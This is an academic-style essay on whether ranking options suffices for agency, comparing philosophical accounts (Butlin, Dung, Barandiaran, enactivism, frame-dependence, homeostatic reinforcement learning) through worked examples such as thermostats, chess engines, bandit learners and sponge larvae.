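In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how much agency a system built on a language model has along three dimensions. One is preference rigidity, or how consistently the system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks. A system that always solves problems the same way, whatever the task requires, is very rigid. The other two are independent operation (how far the system can proceed without human guidance) and goal persistence (how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail).

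Boddy and Joseph suggest finding a direction in a model's activations for each of their three dimensions, as Gilg and colleagues did for preferences, and using it to raise or lower that dimension. Regulators could then set limits, such as low rigidity for systems that run critical infrastructure. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs testing, and they offer the three dimensions as a starting point.

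An earlier study, *Right vs. Right* (2024), measured something similar by giving language models ethical dilemmas and then prompting them to favour the value they had not chosen. When the prompt conveyed this preference only through a few examples, even the most responsive model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed its choice in 44 per cent of cases. How readily models switched also depended on which values were in conflict, so a single score for a model could be misleading.

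Having rigid preferences is different from having an ordering. The instruction about cheese easily changes Gemma's preferences, but Gemma still has an ordering of tasks under each instruction. A low score could also have different causes. A model may change its choice because the user asked it to, which may reflect a stable preference for doing what users want, or because the options appear in reverse order, which is merely erratic. If the delivery robot stopped learning and kept its table of estimates forever, its preferences would become more rigid, but it would hardly become more of an agent.

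## Is ranking options enough to make something an agent?

The delivery robot stores an estimate for each of its actions and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the robot is a simple agent, the ranking may be what makes it one. But an online shop's software can rank laptops from cheapest to most expensive, and hardly anyone would call that software an agent. Anyone who thinks ranking is enough for agency has to explain how the robot differs from the shop's software.

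### Five test cases

The last of these examples comes from Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026).

- A sorting program lists laptops by price.
- A route planner estimates the driving time for several routes and displays them with the fastest at the top. A person does the driving.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 19°C and off when it is above 21°C.
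- A chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores each move it could make, and plays the one with the highest score. Its programmers wrote the scoring rule, which never changes.
- A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor itself on a coral reef. It has only a precursor to a nervous system.

| System | Does it rank anything? | Does the ranking control what it does? | Do results change how it ranks? |
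|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Yes, laptops | Only the order of its list | No |
| Route planner | Yes, routes | Only what it displays | Only if it records how long trips take |
| Thermostat | Only in an observer's description | No, two fixed temperatures do | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, its own moves | Yes | No |
| Sponge larva | Perhaps only in an observer's description | No known ranking does | No known ranking to change |

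The thermostat and the chess engine do respond to the results of what they do. The heating warms the room, and the thermostat then switches it off. The engine's move leads to a new position, which the engine then scores. But neither the thermostat's settings nor the engine's scoring rule changes. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, differs from the engine because the results of its games shaped how it evaluates positions.

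According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention. On that conception, none of the five systems is an agent unless it has intentions, however well it ranks options. But the entry adds that beings incapable of intentional action seem to exhibit genuine agency too. Most accounts of this minimal agency require something other than a ranking.

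### Learning what an output leads to

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, could get a yes in all three columns of the table. For each picture, it assigns probabilities to 1,000 labels, such as "panda". These probabilities rank the labels and determine its answer. During training, an algorithm compared each answer with the correct label and adjusted the network, so its mistakes changed its later rankings.

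In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin uses AlexNet to criticise Fred Dretske's theory of action. Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the world. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts in this sense. But AlexNet also meets Dretske's conditions when it labels a picture of a panda, and Butlin doesn't think it is an agent.

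In Butlin's view, AlexNet is not sensitive to the effects of its outputs. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and no output affects which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward and a new situation, and both depend on what it has just done. To do well over a whole episode, such as a game, it has to learn which actions will let it get more reward later.

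Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. It updates its estimates in much the same way as the delivery robot, and this passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it. Suppose a player can grab a coin worth 2, which ends the game, or open a door that earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All estimates start at 0, and the discount of 0.9 and the halfway updates are the same as the robot's. The first time the system opens the chest, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for the door becomes

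0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

It now ranks the door above the coin, whose estimate can never exceed 2, although opening the door has never earned a reward directly.

Butlin's "instrumental view" is that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of learning that was sensitive to instrumental value. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. Butlin thinks that only systems formed in this way have goals, so a heart has no goal, even though it has a function that it can perform well or badly.

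The instrumental view denies agency to several systems that rank things:

- A planner that searches for the best course of action, using a model its programmers supplied, is not an agent because it hasn't learned. This rules out the chess engine.
- Engineers could use supervised learning to train a system to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The copy would not be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to what its outputs led to.
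- Some translation programs draft several sentences and output the most probable one. They compare whole sentences, but don't choose one for its effect on later inputs.
- A "bandit" learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines with different average payouts. It isn't generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces.

The bandit learner is the most difficult case for Butlin because it ranks its options by estimated reward, acts on the ranking, and revises it based on the results. If a system can do all this without being an agent, ranking options is rarely enough for agency.

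Butlin's reason for excluding it is also open to question, because a choice can change what the learner knows even if it doesn't change the machines. Suppose ten plays remain. One machine always pays 0.6. The other pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. If the learner sticks to the safe machine, it earns 6. If it tries the unknown machine once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect

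0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 × 0.6) = 7.7.

The first play of the unknown machine is worth only 0.5 on average, so the learner gives up 0.1 to learn about the machine. If it had learned to do this over many such games, it would be choosing an output for its consequences, and Butlin's word "generally" allows us to call it an agent. A simpler learner that keeps a running average for each machine and usually plays the one with the higher average would still fail his test.

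Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that pass can also act for reasons if they search ahead with a model of their environment. DQN just looks up its estimates, whereas an algorithm called R-Max learns where each action leads and how much reward each situation brings. R-Max then works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins the most rewarding one. Both systems rank their actions, but only R-Max derives its ranking from facts about what the actions would lead to, and Butlin regards these facts as its reasons.

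### Does an agent have to have learned?

On the instrumental view, AlphaZero could be an agent while a hand-written engine that plays exactly the same moves is not. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that agents control what they do, and that control requires the mechanism behind the behaviour to belong to the agent. According to Räz, a system comes to own its mechanism only by learning, which is a reason to treat the two systems differently.

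Räz illustrates this with a program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right. At first the program doesn't respond usefully to the arrows, but rewards for successful blocks gradually teach it which way to go. As it learns, its designers decide less and less of what it does. Räz accepts that on this view newborns are not agents.

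Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design can produce the same connections. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement we would have to count thermostats as agents, as well as plants like the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He concedes that this doesn't fully justify the requirement. The reply won't persuade anyone who is willing to call a thermostat a very simple agent, and the requirement may exclude too much. If the sponge larva inherits all its responses, the requirement rules it out as an agent, even if it is skilled at finding a place to settle.

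Butlin holds that a trained system remains an agent after engineers stop it from learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On this view, the delivery robot would still be an agent if it never updated its table again. Kagan and colleagues seem committed to saying it would not, even though its ranking would be the same, since they require that a system's way of responding keep changing as a result of its own activity.

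### Agency in several dimensions

Some philosophers avoid drawing a single line. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking out some states and avoiding others;
- autonomy, or being active without someone else's prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
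- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's account;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

Dung thinks a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent at all. A system has a goal if it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them, so that attributing the goal helps us predict or understand what it does. All living things meet this low standard, and so does a chess engine. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. The sorting program presumably fails for the same reason, even though it ranks things.

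Ranking comes in higher up the same dimension. Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which a system learns the values of actions, from control in which it works out their expected values from the outcomes they would have. Only the second is goal-directed in his more demanding sense. He thinks Butlin's model-based systems do no more than this when they search ahead. In his view, acting for reasons requires more, such as having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them.

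The route planner lacks even minimal efficacy, because it only presents information to a person who then acts. If engineers connected it to a car's steering, it would gain efficacy without any change in how it ranks routes. Similarly, someone with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with her eyes has very little efficacy but may be at the top of all of Dung's other dimensions.

On this account, one system has more agency than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule, which the forager also used to rank its four patches, leaves many pairs unranked. AlphaZero plans much better than a sponge larva, but the larva starts moving on its own and swims in a real sea, so neither has more agency overall.

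Chai and Railton propose seven capacities instead of five dimensions. An agent may be able, to varying degrees, to

1. represent its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours available to it;
2. have goals or a value function and direct its resources towards them;
3. assign expected values to the available behaviours;
4. select and initiate a behaviour;
5. plan and monitor sequences of actions;
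6. learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. do all this more or less without outside control.

Ranking options by expected benefit and acting on the ranking would use the third and fourth capacities. But Chai and Railton don't require every decision to rest on expected value, since they allow an agent to select its behaviour by "relative expected value or other criteria".

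They think that a motion-sensitive light switch has little agency, since it only triggers a fixed response. But they see little reason to deny that the sponge larva is a limited kind of agent, or that a robot vacuum cleaner is one if it learns a map of the room and starts up when it detects dust. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but only the larva uses what it senses and its own resources to accomplish something. They also report that people don't usually count image classifiers or programs that identify protein structures as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. The route planner has much in common with them.

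If agency has several dimensions, "Is ranking enough?" has no single answer. A system that ranks its options has one or two of Chai and Railton's capacities, and it could have them even if it never learns and acts only on a person's instructions. Dung gives a minimum for agency, but a system can meet it by reliably keeping away from harm, without comparing any options.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

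In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency, which concern a system's organisation and its relation to its surroundings. The system must distinguish itself from its environment without depending on an observer to mark it off (individuality). It must be an active source of its interaction with the environment (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate this interaction according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail (normativity). They test these conditions on five cases.

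| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell that water or dissolved substances enter passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The kitten is presumably an agent in other interactions, such as chasing a beetle, but here its mother acts for it.

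Asymmetry is hard to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a bird gliding on the wind is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. A statistical test of what influences what may not help either, because in mid-air someone diving off a cliff is hard to distinguish from someone falling. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent repeatedly alters the conditions of its interaction with the environment. The diver does this by jumping, although gravity causes the motion after that.

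None of the three conditions requires ranking. The bacterium meets them whether or not anything inside it ranks its options. The chess engine ranks its moves very well but seems to fail two of the conditions, because people decide which software and hardware count as "the engine" and decided that it should try to win. Barandiaran and colleagues say that observers likewise treat robots as units and judge them by criteria the observers find useful. Their definition doesn't restrict agency to living things, but it requires a network of processes that sustain one another, and the system's norms must come from what that network needs to keep going.

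Butlin, Dung, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss all five of the original test cases, but their criteria suggest the following verdicts.

| System | Dung | Butlin | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | No | No | No |
| Route planner | Probably not | No | No |
| Thermostat | Possibly | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No |
| Sponge larva | Yes | Only if it learns in the right way | Yes |

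The chess engine has the clearest ranking of its options, but it counts as an agent only under Dung's criteria. The larva counts as an agent under at least as many sets of criteria, though it isn't known to rank its options.

Other definitions would change the verdicts again. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, February 2026) argues that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. That definition would probably include the chess engine and exclude the larva. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, goals that adapt to circumstances, and an awareness of its state that persists between interactions. A chess engine that treats every position as a new problem would fail the third requirement, and it may also fail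 the second because its aim of winning is fixed.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't tell whether a system is an agent by examining the system alone. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, but treat having a goal and adapting to pursue it as separate properties. They argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of these choices a reference frame.

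A thermostat that aims for 20°C shows how two reasonable frames can lead to opposite verdicts.

| Question | A generous frame | A strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Where is its boundary? | Around the sensor, switch and heater | Around the sensor and switch |
| What is the source of the heating? | The thermostat, if we consider only the temperature and the switch | The person who set the dial, if we include her |
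| Does it have a goal? | Yes, because "keep the room near 20°C" predicts what it does | No, because its wiring predicts this just as well |
| Does it adapt? | Yes, because its output changes with the temperature | No, because its rule never changes |

The thermostat is an agent in the generous frame but not in the strict one, although nothing about the device differs between them.

Abel and colleagues support each part of the argument with earlier work. For example, they cite research by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal diagrams, where the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. On goals, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". As with orderings that fit any behaviour, we need some further principle to separate real goals from trivial ones.

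Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of an observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection seems too quick. A train's speed is also relative to a frame, but once we choose the ground as the frame, anyone can measure it. Similarly, once we decide what counts as adapting, whether the thermostat adapts is a matter of fact.

A better objection is that, contrary to what Abel and colleagues claim, the choice between frames isn't arbitrary just because several are possible. Some boundaries may explain more than others. A boundary around a bacterium's membrane separates processes that sustain one another from processes that don't, whereas a boundary around half the bacterium and some nearby water does not. Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's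 appeal to usefulness could become a principle for doing so.

If a system counts as an agent only relative to a frame, which includes a choice of where to draw the system's boundary, then no minimal condition for agency applies without a frame, including the condition that an agent rank its own options. If we draw the boundary around a route planner alone, its options are the lists it could display. If we draw it around the planner and a driver who always takes the top route, the options are the routes, and the ranking controls where the combined system goes.

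We also have to keep the same frame throughout an argument about orderings. Someone may call the thermostat an agent because they can predict its behaviour by attributing a goal to it. They have then also attributed an as-if ordering to it, in which temperatures near 20°C rank above the rest. It would be unfair to then count only stored rankings and present the thermostat as an agent without an ordering.

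Minimal conditions for agency can still be informative. A person is an agent in any reasonable frame, while a rock is one only if "roll downhill" counts as a goal. We could therefore require a system to qualify in a wide range of reasonable frames, but we would then need to explain which frames are reasonable.

### The best case for sufficiency

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply to many of these cases by adding three requirements:

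- The system represents the ordering. It isn't just an observer's summary of what the system does.
- The ordering controls what the system does.
- The items in the ordering are things the system itself could do.

These requirements give plausible results for most of the test cases. The sorting program ranks laptops rather than its own possible actions, and the route planner ranks the driver's options. The thermostat stores two temperatures but no ranking of "heat" against "don't heat", and the larva may not store a ranking of anything. The requirements also exclude the robot that only twitches, since its utility function exists only in an observer's description. Only the chess engine remains, and many people would be willing to call it a simple kind of agent.

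But the requirements add a great deal to ranking. The route planner would meet all three if it were connected to a car's steering. It would still estimate driving times and order the routes exactly as before, so on this view its control of the car makes it an agent. Control and having options of one's own are close to what Barandiaran and colleagues call asymmetry and individuality. The steering network discussed earlier also controls a car, without ranking any angles. So if the connected planner seems more like an agent than the disconnected one, its ranking may have little to do with that.

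The last requirement may also be circular. If an option is by definition something an agent could do, then only agents have options, and anything that ranks its own options is trivially an agent. We can avoid this by using the looser definition suggested earlier for bacteria, on which a system's options are the things it would do if its internal state were different. But then very simple machines meet the requirement. For example, a parcel sorter in a warehouse might measure the free space in each of its chutes, rank the chutes, and tip every parcel into the emptiest one. It represents an ordering of things it could do, and the ordering controls what it does.

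The defender could accept that the parcel sorter is an agent, as Dung accepts that a bacterium is. Or she could add that an agent must rank its options by the results it expects from them, whereas the sorter ranks chutes only by how full they are now. This second reply brings her close to Adlam and colleagues, whose agents use a world-model to compare the likely results of their actions. They defend this notion of agency by pointing out that naturalistic accounts of free will and moral responsibility typically presuppose it. If their conditions are enough for agency, the chess engine may well qualify, but the thermostat and the parcel sorter do not. Ranking would then be only part of what makes the engine an agent, along with its ability to predict and its control over its moves.

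Even with these additions, the sufficiency claim allows a ranking to come from any source. The chess engine's programmers could reverse its scoring rule so that it ranked the worst moves highest. It would then play to lose and still meet every requirement.

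## Must the values behind the ranking be the agent's own?

If programmers reverse a chess engine's scoring rule so that it plays to lose, nothing goes wrong for the engine, because winning was good only by a rule they wrote. But nobody could make starvation good for a bacterium by rewriting a rule. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that a machine can't be an agent, however well it ranks its options, because the values behind its ranking belong to someone else.

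Values can be an agent's own in several senses. They may have originated with the agent, the agent may work them out for itself, or the agent may be the one that loses if things go badly. Something could have values of its own in one of these senses but not in another.

### Having something to lose

Enactive theories hold that minds arise from the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves. Organisational theories describe a living thing as a set of processes that sustain one another. Both explain an organism's norms in terms of self-maintenance.

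A cell makes its own proteins, nucleic acids and fats, maintains the conditions in which they assemble, and controls what crosses its membrane. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that the cell's first goal is to keep doing this, and that nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people, so it acts only on someone's behalf. Jaeger grants that some programs select their own objectives from a range, but thinks their goals still ultimately come from outside. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) similarly conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that a machine that seems to be an agent reflects the agency of its makers.

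*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that because a living system can fall apart, some courses of events preserve it and others destroy it, and that this difference defines success and failure without a target set in advance. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that machine learning has no equivalent, because people supply the labels a classifier must match, the target state a planner must reach, and the reward function a reinforcement learner must satisfy.

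Survival alone gives an organism only a coarse ordering. Outcomes it survives pass and the others fail, just as dishes either met the satisficing diner's standard or didn't. A bacterium may survive in both weak and strong sugar solutions, so survival alone doesn't explain why it swims towards the stronger one. Self-maintenance may not be enough for agency either. *A Matter of Time* also requires an agent to adjust how it engages with its surroundings in light of what hasn't happened yet.

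### Who hands out the reward?

A program learning to play a video game receives its score as a number, through a channel that carries nothing else. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals have no obvious equivalent. An animal senses the taste of an apple like anything else, and has to work out how good that taste is. They call this the reward paradox, because reinforcement learning explains behaviour by rewards from the environment, but natural environments supply only things to sense.

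The value of a thing also depends on who is sensing it. A hamburger is worth more to someone hungry than to someone nervous before an exam, and it may be worth nothing to a vegetarian.

This is a problem for a theory of animals, and it doesn't clearly separate them from machines. A cleaning robot could also calculate its reward from its own camera images, without anyone supplying it. Some artificial learners compute an extra reward for exploring. But their designers chose the formulas, so a system can compute its own reward without being the source of the standard it applies.

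### Distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula that animals might use. A set point is the level at which the body tries to keep a quantity such as temperature or blood sugar. The animal's drive, D, is the distance between its present state and its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in that distance:

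reward = D(before) − D(after).

If an animal is 5 units of water below its set point, a drink of 2 units leaves it 3 units below, and the reward is the reduction in distance, 5 − 3 = 2. If it is only 1 unit below, the same drink takes it 1 unit above, and the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The value of the drink depends on how much water the animal already has.

With several needs, the distances have to be combined. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, and we measure distance in a straight line, as on a map. It starts √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away from having enough of both.

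| What it takes | Food still missing | Water still missing | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of food | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 units of water | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 units of each | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.76 |

The animal ranks the mixture first, then the water, then the food. Juechems and Summerfield regard this preference for mixtures as a strength of the theory, because early conditioning experiments found that a cue for both food and water had more value than an equivalent cue for just one. The needs remain separate quantities, but the reward is a single number, so the animal still has a complete ordering at each moment under this theory.

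The formula also explains why an animal that pursues reward would look after its body, provided it discounts later rewards. Suppose one course of action takes it from 5 units away to 3 and then to 0, while another takes it from 5 to 9 and then to 0. The rewards add up to 5 in both cases, although the second course might kill it. If the second reward counts for only 0.9 of its value, the totals are

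safer course: 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7  
riskier course: −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the set points.

A learner of this kind can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner learns the same response, because warming up in advance reduces the total deviation.

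Some motivation doesn't fit the formula. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things just because they like them.

They nevertheless extend the theory to human goals such as becoming a lawyer, which they treat as set points too. Some taxi drivers, for example, go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. In an experiment by Juechems and others, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice restored the balance. But the payment rule rewarded people for keeping the numbers balanced, so this is weak evidence that people have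 set points of their own for such things.

The extension is also circular, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, the account doesn't explain where the first goals came from. Set points for food and water are presumably innate. Juechems and Summerfield mention the influence of friends and advertising on ambitions, but admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

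### Evolution as the designer

Innate set points came from natural selection. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon use evolution to answer Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's complaint that reinforcement learning relies too readily on the reward hypothesis. Hamidi and Deacon also address the complaint that the field has no formal account of what an agent is, but they think evolution alone can't supply one.

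Discussing the reward hypothesis, Hamidi and Deacon observe that engineers choose the objectives of artificial learners, whereas evolution supplied those of animals. Evolution applies one minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, rather than scoring each objective. A population that keeps producing new variants can still meet many objectives at once. A hare that sees foxes well but runs slowly may die, and so may a fast hare with poor eyesight. The survivors tend to see and run well enough, although nothing set the value of eyesight relative to speed.

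Hamidi and Deacon suggest that a similar process might occur within one animal's lifetime, through mechanisms they call hypothetical. Patterns of brain activity would copy themselves with variations and compete, and different populations of patterns would serve different objectives.

This is a plausible account of how animals came to have many goals, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward of 1 for surviving to reproduce and 0 otherwise is also a scalar. The minimal criterion also doesn't determine how a hare ranks grazing against hiding at a given moment.

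Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't explain agency, because natural selection has no aims and needs things that already maintain and copy themselves. A molecule of DNA or RNA can't do this on its own, because something has to read it. They therefore start from metabolism, by which an organism takes in energy and materials to avoid equilibrium with its surroundings, which would be death. They think a theory of agency must begin with a formal account of the simplest living process, though such an account isn't enough to explain human agency.

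They extend this to reinforcement learning, arguing that insofar as the reward function originates in evolution or homeostasis, the theory of the agent must begin with a body that has to keep itself going. A reward function designed by an engineer may have neither origin, so the argument doesn't show that a learner with such a reward function isn't an agent.

### Nobody chose their basic values

Defenders of machine agency can also point to evolution, which made babies like sugar and dislike pain without their agreement. If a machine's values aren't its own because designers fixed them, ours may not be our own either. Nor could anyone choose all her values, because she would need some values to choose by.

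*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* accepts much of this. It argues that if natural selection has shaped an organism's goal-directed behaviour, the organism no more causes that behaviour than a robot lawnmower causes its own. Agency begins where selection has not already determined what the organism will do. When a lion approaches a grazing gazelle, one inherited mechanism prompts the gazelle to eat and another prompts it to run. The gazelle may have no inherited instruction for settling this particular conflict, in which case it has to settle the conflict itself.

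On this view, a ranking that settles every choice counts against agency. The paper distinguishes deliberation from calculation, and holds that an agent stops deliberating once it has fixed values and a rule for maximising them. This seems too strict. Someone who buys the cheaper of two otherwise identical train tickets follows her ranking and rule exactly, but she is still acting.

An enactivist can answer the point about evolution differently, by saying that what matters is whether the agent's present activity keeps it in existence, not its consent or history. If chemists assembled a living cell from scratch, it would have no ancestors, but it would still fall apart if it stopped taking in nutrients. This position is better than one that relies on where values came from, but an enactivist who takes it can no longer object that a machine's goals are not its own because people assigned them.

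It also has trouble with values that conflict with survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a uniquely human exception. But a hunger striker's cause is at least as much her own as her appetite is. If so, a value can belong to an agent without helping to keep her alive.

Another test of whether an agent's goals are its own is whether anyone else has authority over them. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. A delivery robot whose owner can revoke its goals is a delegated agent. If the owner set the goals but gave up all authority over them, the robot is autonomous. On this account the robot is an agent in both cases, and the owner's authority affects only what kind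 of agent it is.

### Inside or outside the agent?

Another reply is that whether reward comes from inside or outside the agent depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Reinforcement learning theory can treat an animal's hunger as part of its environment, just like an apple. Similarly, if the delivery robot carries the program that computes its reward, the reward comes from inside the agent only if we count that program as part of the agent.

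| Boundary | Animal | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Around the part that chooses | Signals of hunger arrive from outside | Reward arrives from outside |
| Around the whole body or machine | The animal computes its own reward | The robot computes its own reward |

The robot and the animal match in each row. The robot's reward looks external and the animal's internal only if we draw a narrower boundary around the robot than around the animal.

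Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to treat moods and moral convictions as part of the environment. This is a reasonable objection to describing a person with the narrow boundary, but we can still use the wide one for both systems. The enactivist's stronger response is that redrawing the boundary changes whether we call the reward internal, but not what happens to the animal if it stops eating. As with other frame-dependent features of agency, some facts about the system stay the same in every frame.

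### A machine with needs

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes artificial learners trained on homeostatic rewards. Suppose engineers give the delivery robot such a reward, with a set point for its battery. The robot earns 2 when its charge rises from 5 units below the set point to 3 units below, and it learns to visit the charging station before long trips.

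The robot now computes a reward from its own condition, and its behaviour helps to keep it running. But the engineers could move the set point to an empty battery. The same formula would then give the robot a reward of 2 for going from 5 units above empty to 3, and the robot would learn to drain its battery. The calculation is connected with self-maintenance only because the engineers set it up that way. A flat battery also does the robot little harm, since someone can recharge it the next day.

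Whether a more elaborate machine could meet the enactive demand depends on the version of enactivism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which ties autonomy to metabolism, from softer organisational views that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. These criteria suggest the following verdicts.

| Machine | Softer view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|
| Earns reward for keeping its battery charged | Probably not | No |
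| Also loses its memory and control program for good if the battery runs flat | Unclear | No |
| Also finds its own energy and repairs or replaces its parts | Probably | Only if it produces its own components by something like metabolism |

All three machines could rank their options in the same way. The rows differ in how much the machine's existence depends on what it does. A defender of the enactive demand is therefore adding a second condition for agency, alongside ranking, rather than describing a better kind of ranking.

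*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies similar criteria to ChatGPT and denies that it is an agent, because people maintain it and its training objective comes from outside it. The paper also cites ChatGPT's failure to notice its own mistakes. This failure is evidence of its abilities in 2024, but it doesn't bear on whether ChatGPT has anything to lose, because even a later model that caught every mistake wouldn't depend on doing so for its existence.

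### Are organisms agents, or only like agents?

The contrast with machines assumes that organisms really are agents, and biologists and philosophers disagree about that. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, claim there is no life without agency. In *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the idea that organisms are agents from the idea that they merely act as if they were. He thinks "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond flexibly, an ability biologists have always recognised.

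James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, tells Quanta that agency is a psychological concept that belongs in descriptions of people, who have intentions and deliberate. He accepts that organisms are goal-directed, but regards this as an adaptation. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their states of mind. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) add that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the relevant behaviour better than agency does. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that anyone who claimed mechanisms and selection couldn't explain agency would need strong evidence, but replies that DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too broad.

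The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, says they have misunderstood it. She uses "agency" to mean a physical capacity that involves no conscious desire, and considers its existence a testable hypothesis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks all living things can act for reasons of their own, but distrusts definitions that make agency all or nothing.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest a practical test: whether a biological entity would maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A bacterium usually would, and so would a honeybee colony. A gene or a heart would not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger. Entities that pass are candidates for having goals, in a weak sense that physics and chemistry could in principle explain.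 It can still be useful to say that a heart is for pumping blood, but this doesn't make the heart a candidate.

By this test, which assumes no mysterious force, organisms have a better claim to goals than their parts do. But Bourrat and Barron deliberately avoid deciding whether a candidate really has goals, and they restrict the test to biology. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti instead define an agent by what it does, whatever it is made of. An agent, for them, processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They allow that a system of four electrons might qualify.

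### Facts and the word "agent"

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them:

- whether people have set points for money or status as they do for water;
- whether patterns of brain activity compete and copy themselves as Hamidi and Deacon suggest;
- whether selection has already shaped how a gazelle resolves a conflict between eating and fleeing;
- whether biologists who treat organisms as agents make discoveries that others miss;
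- whether anyone can build a machine that maintains itself by its own activity.

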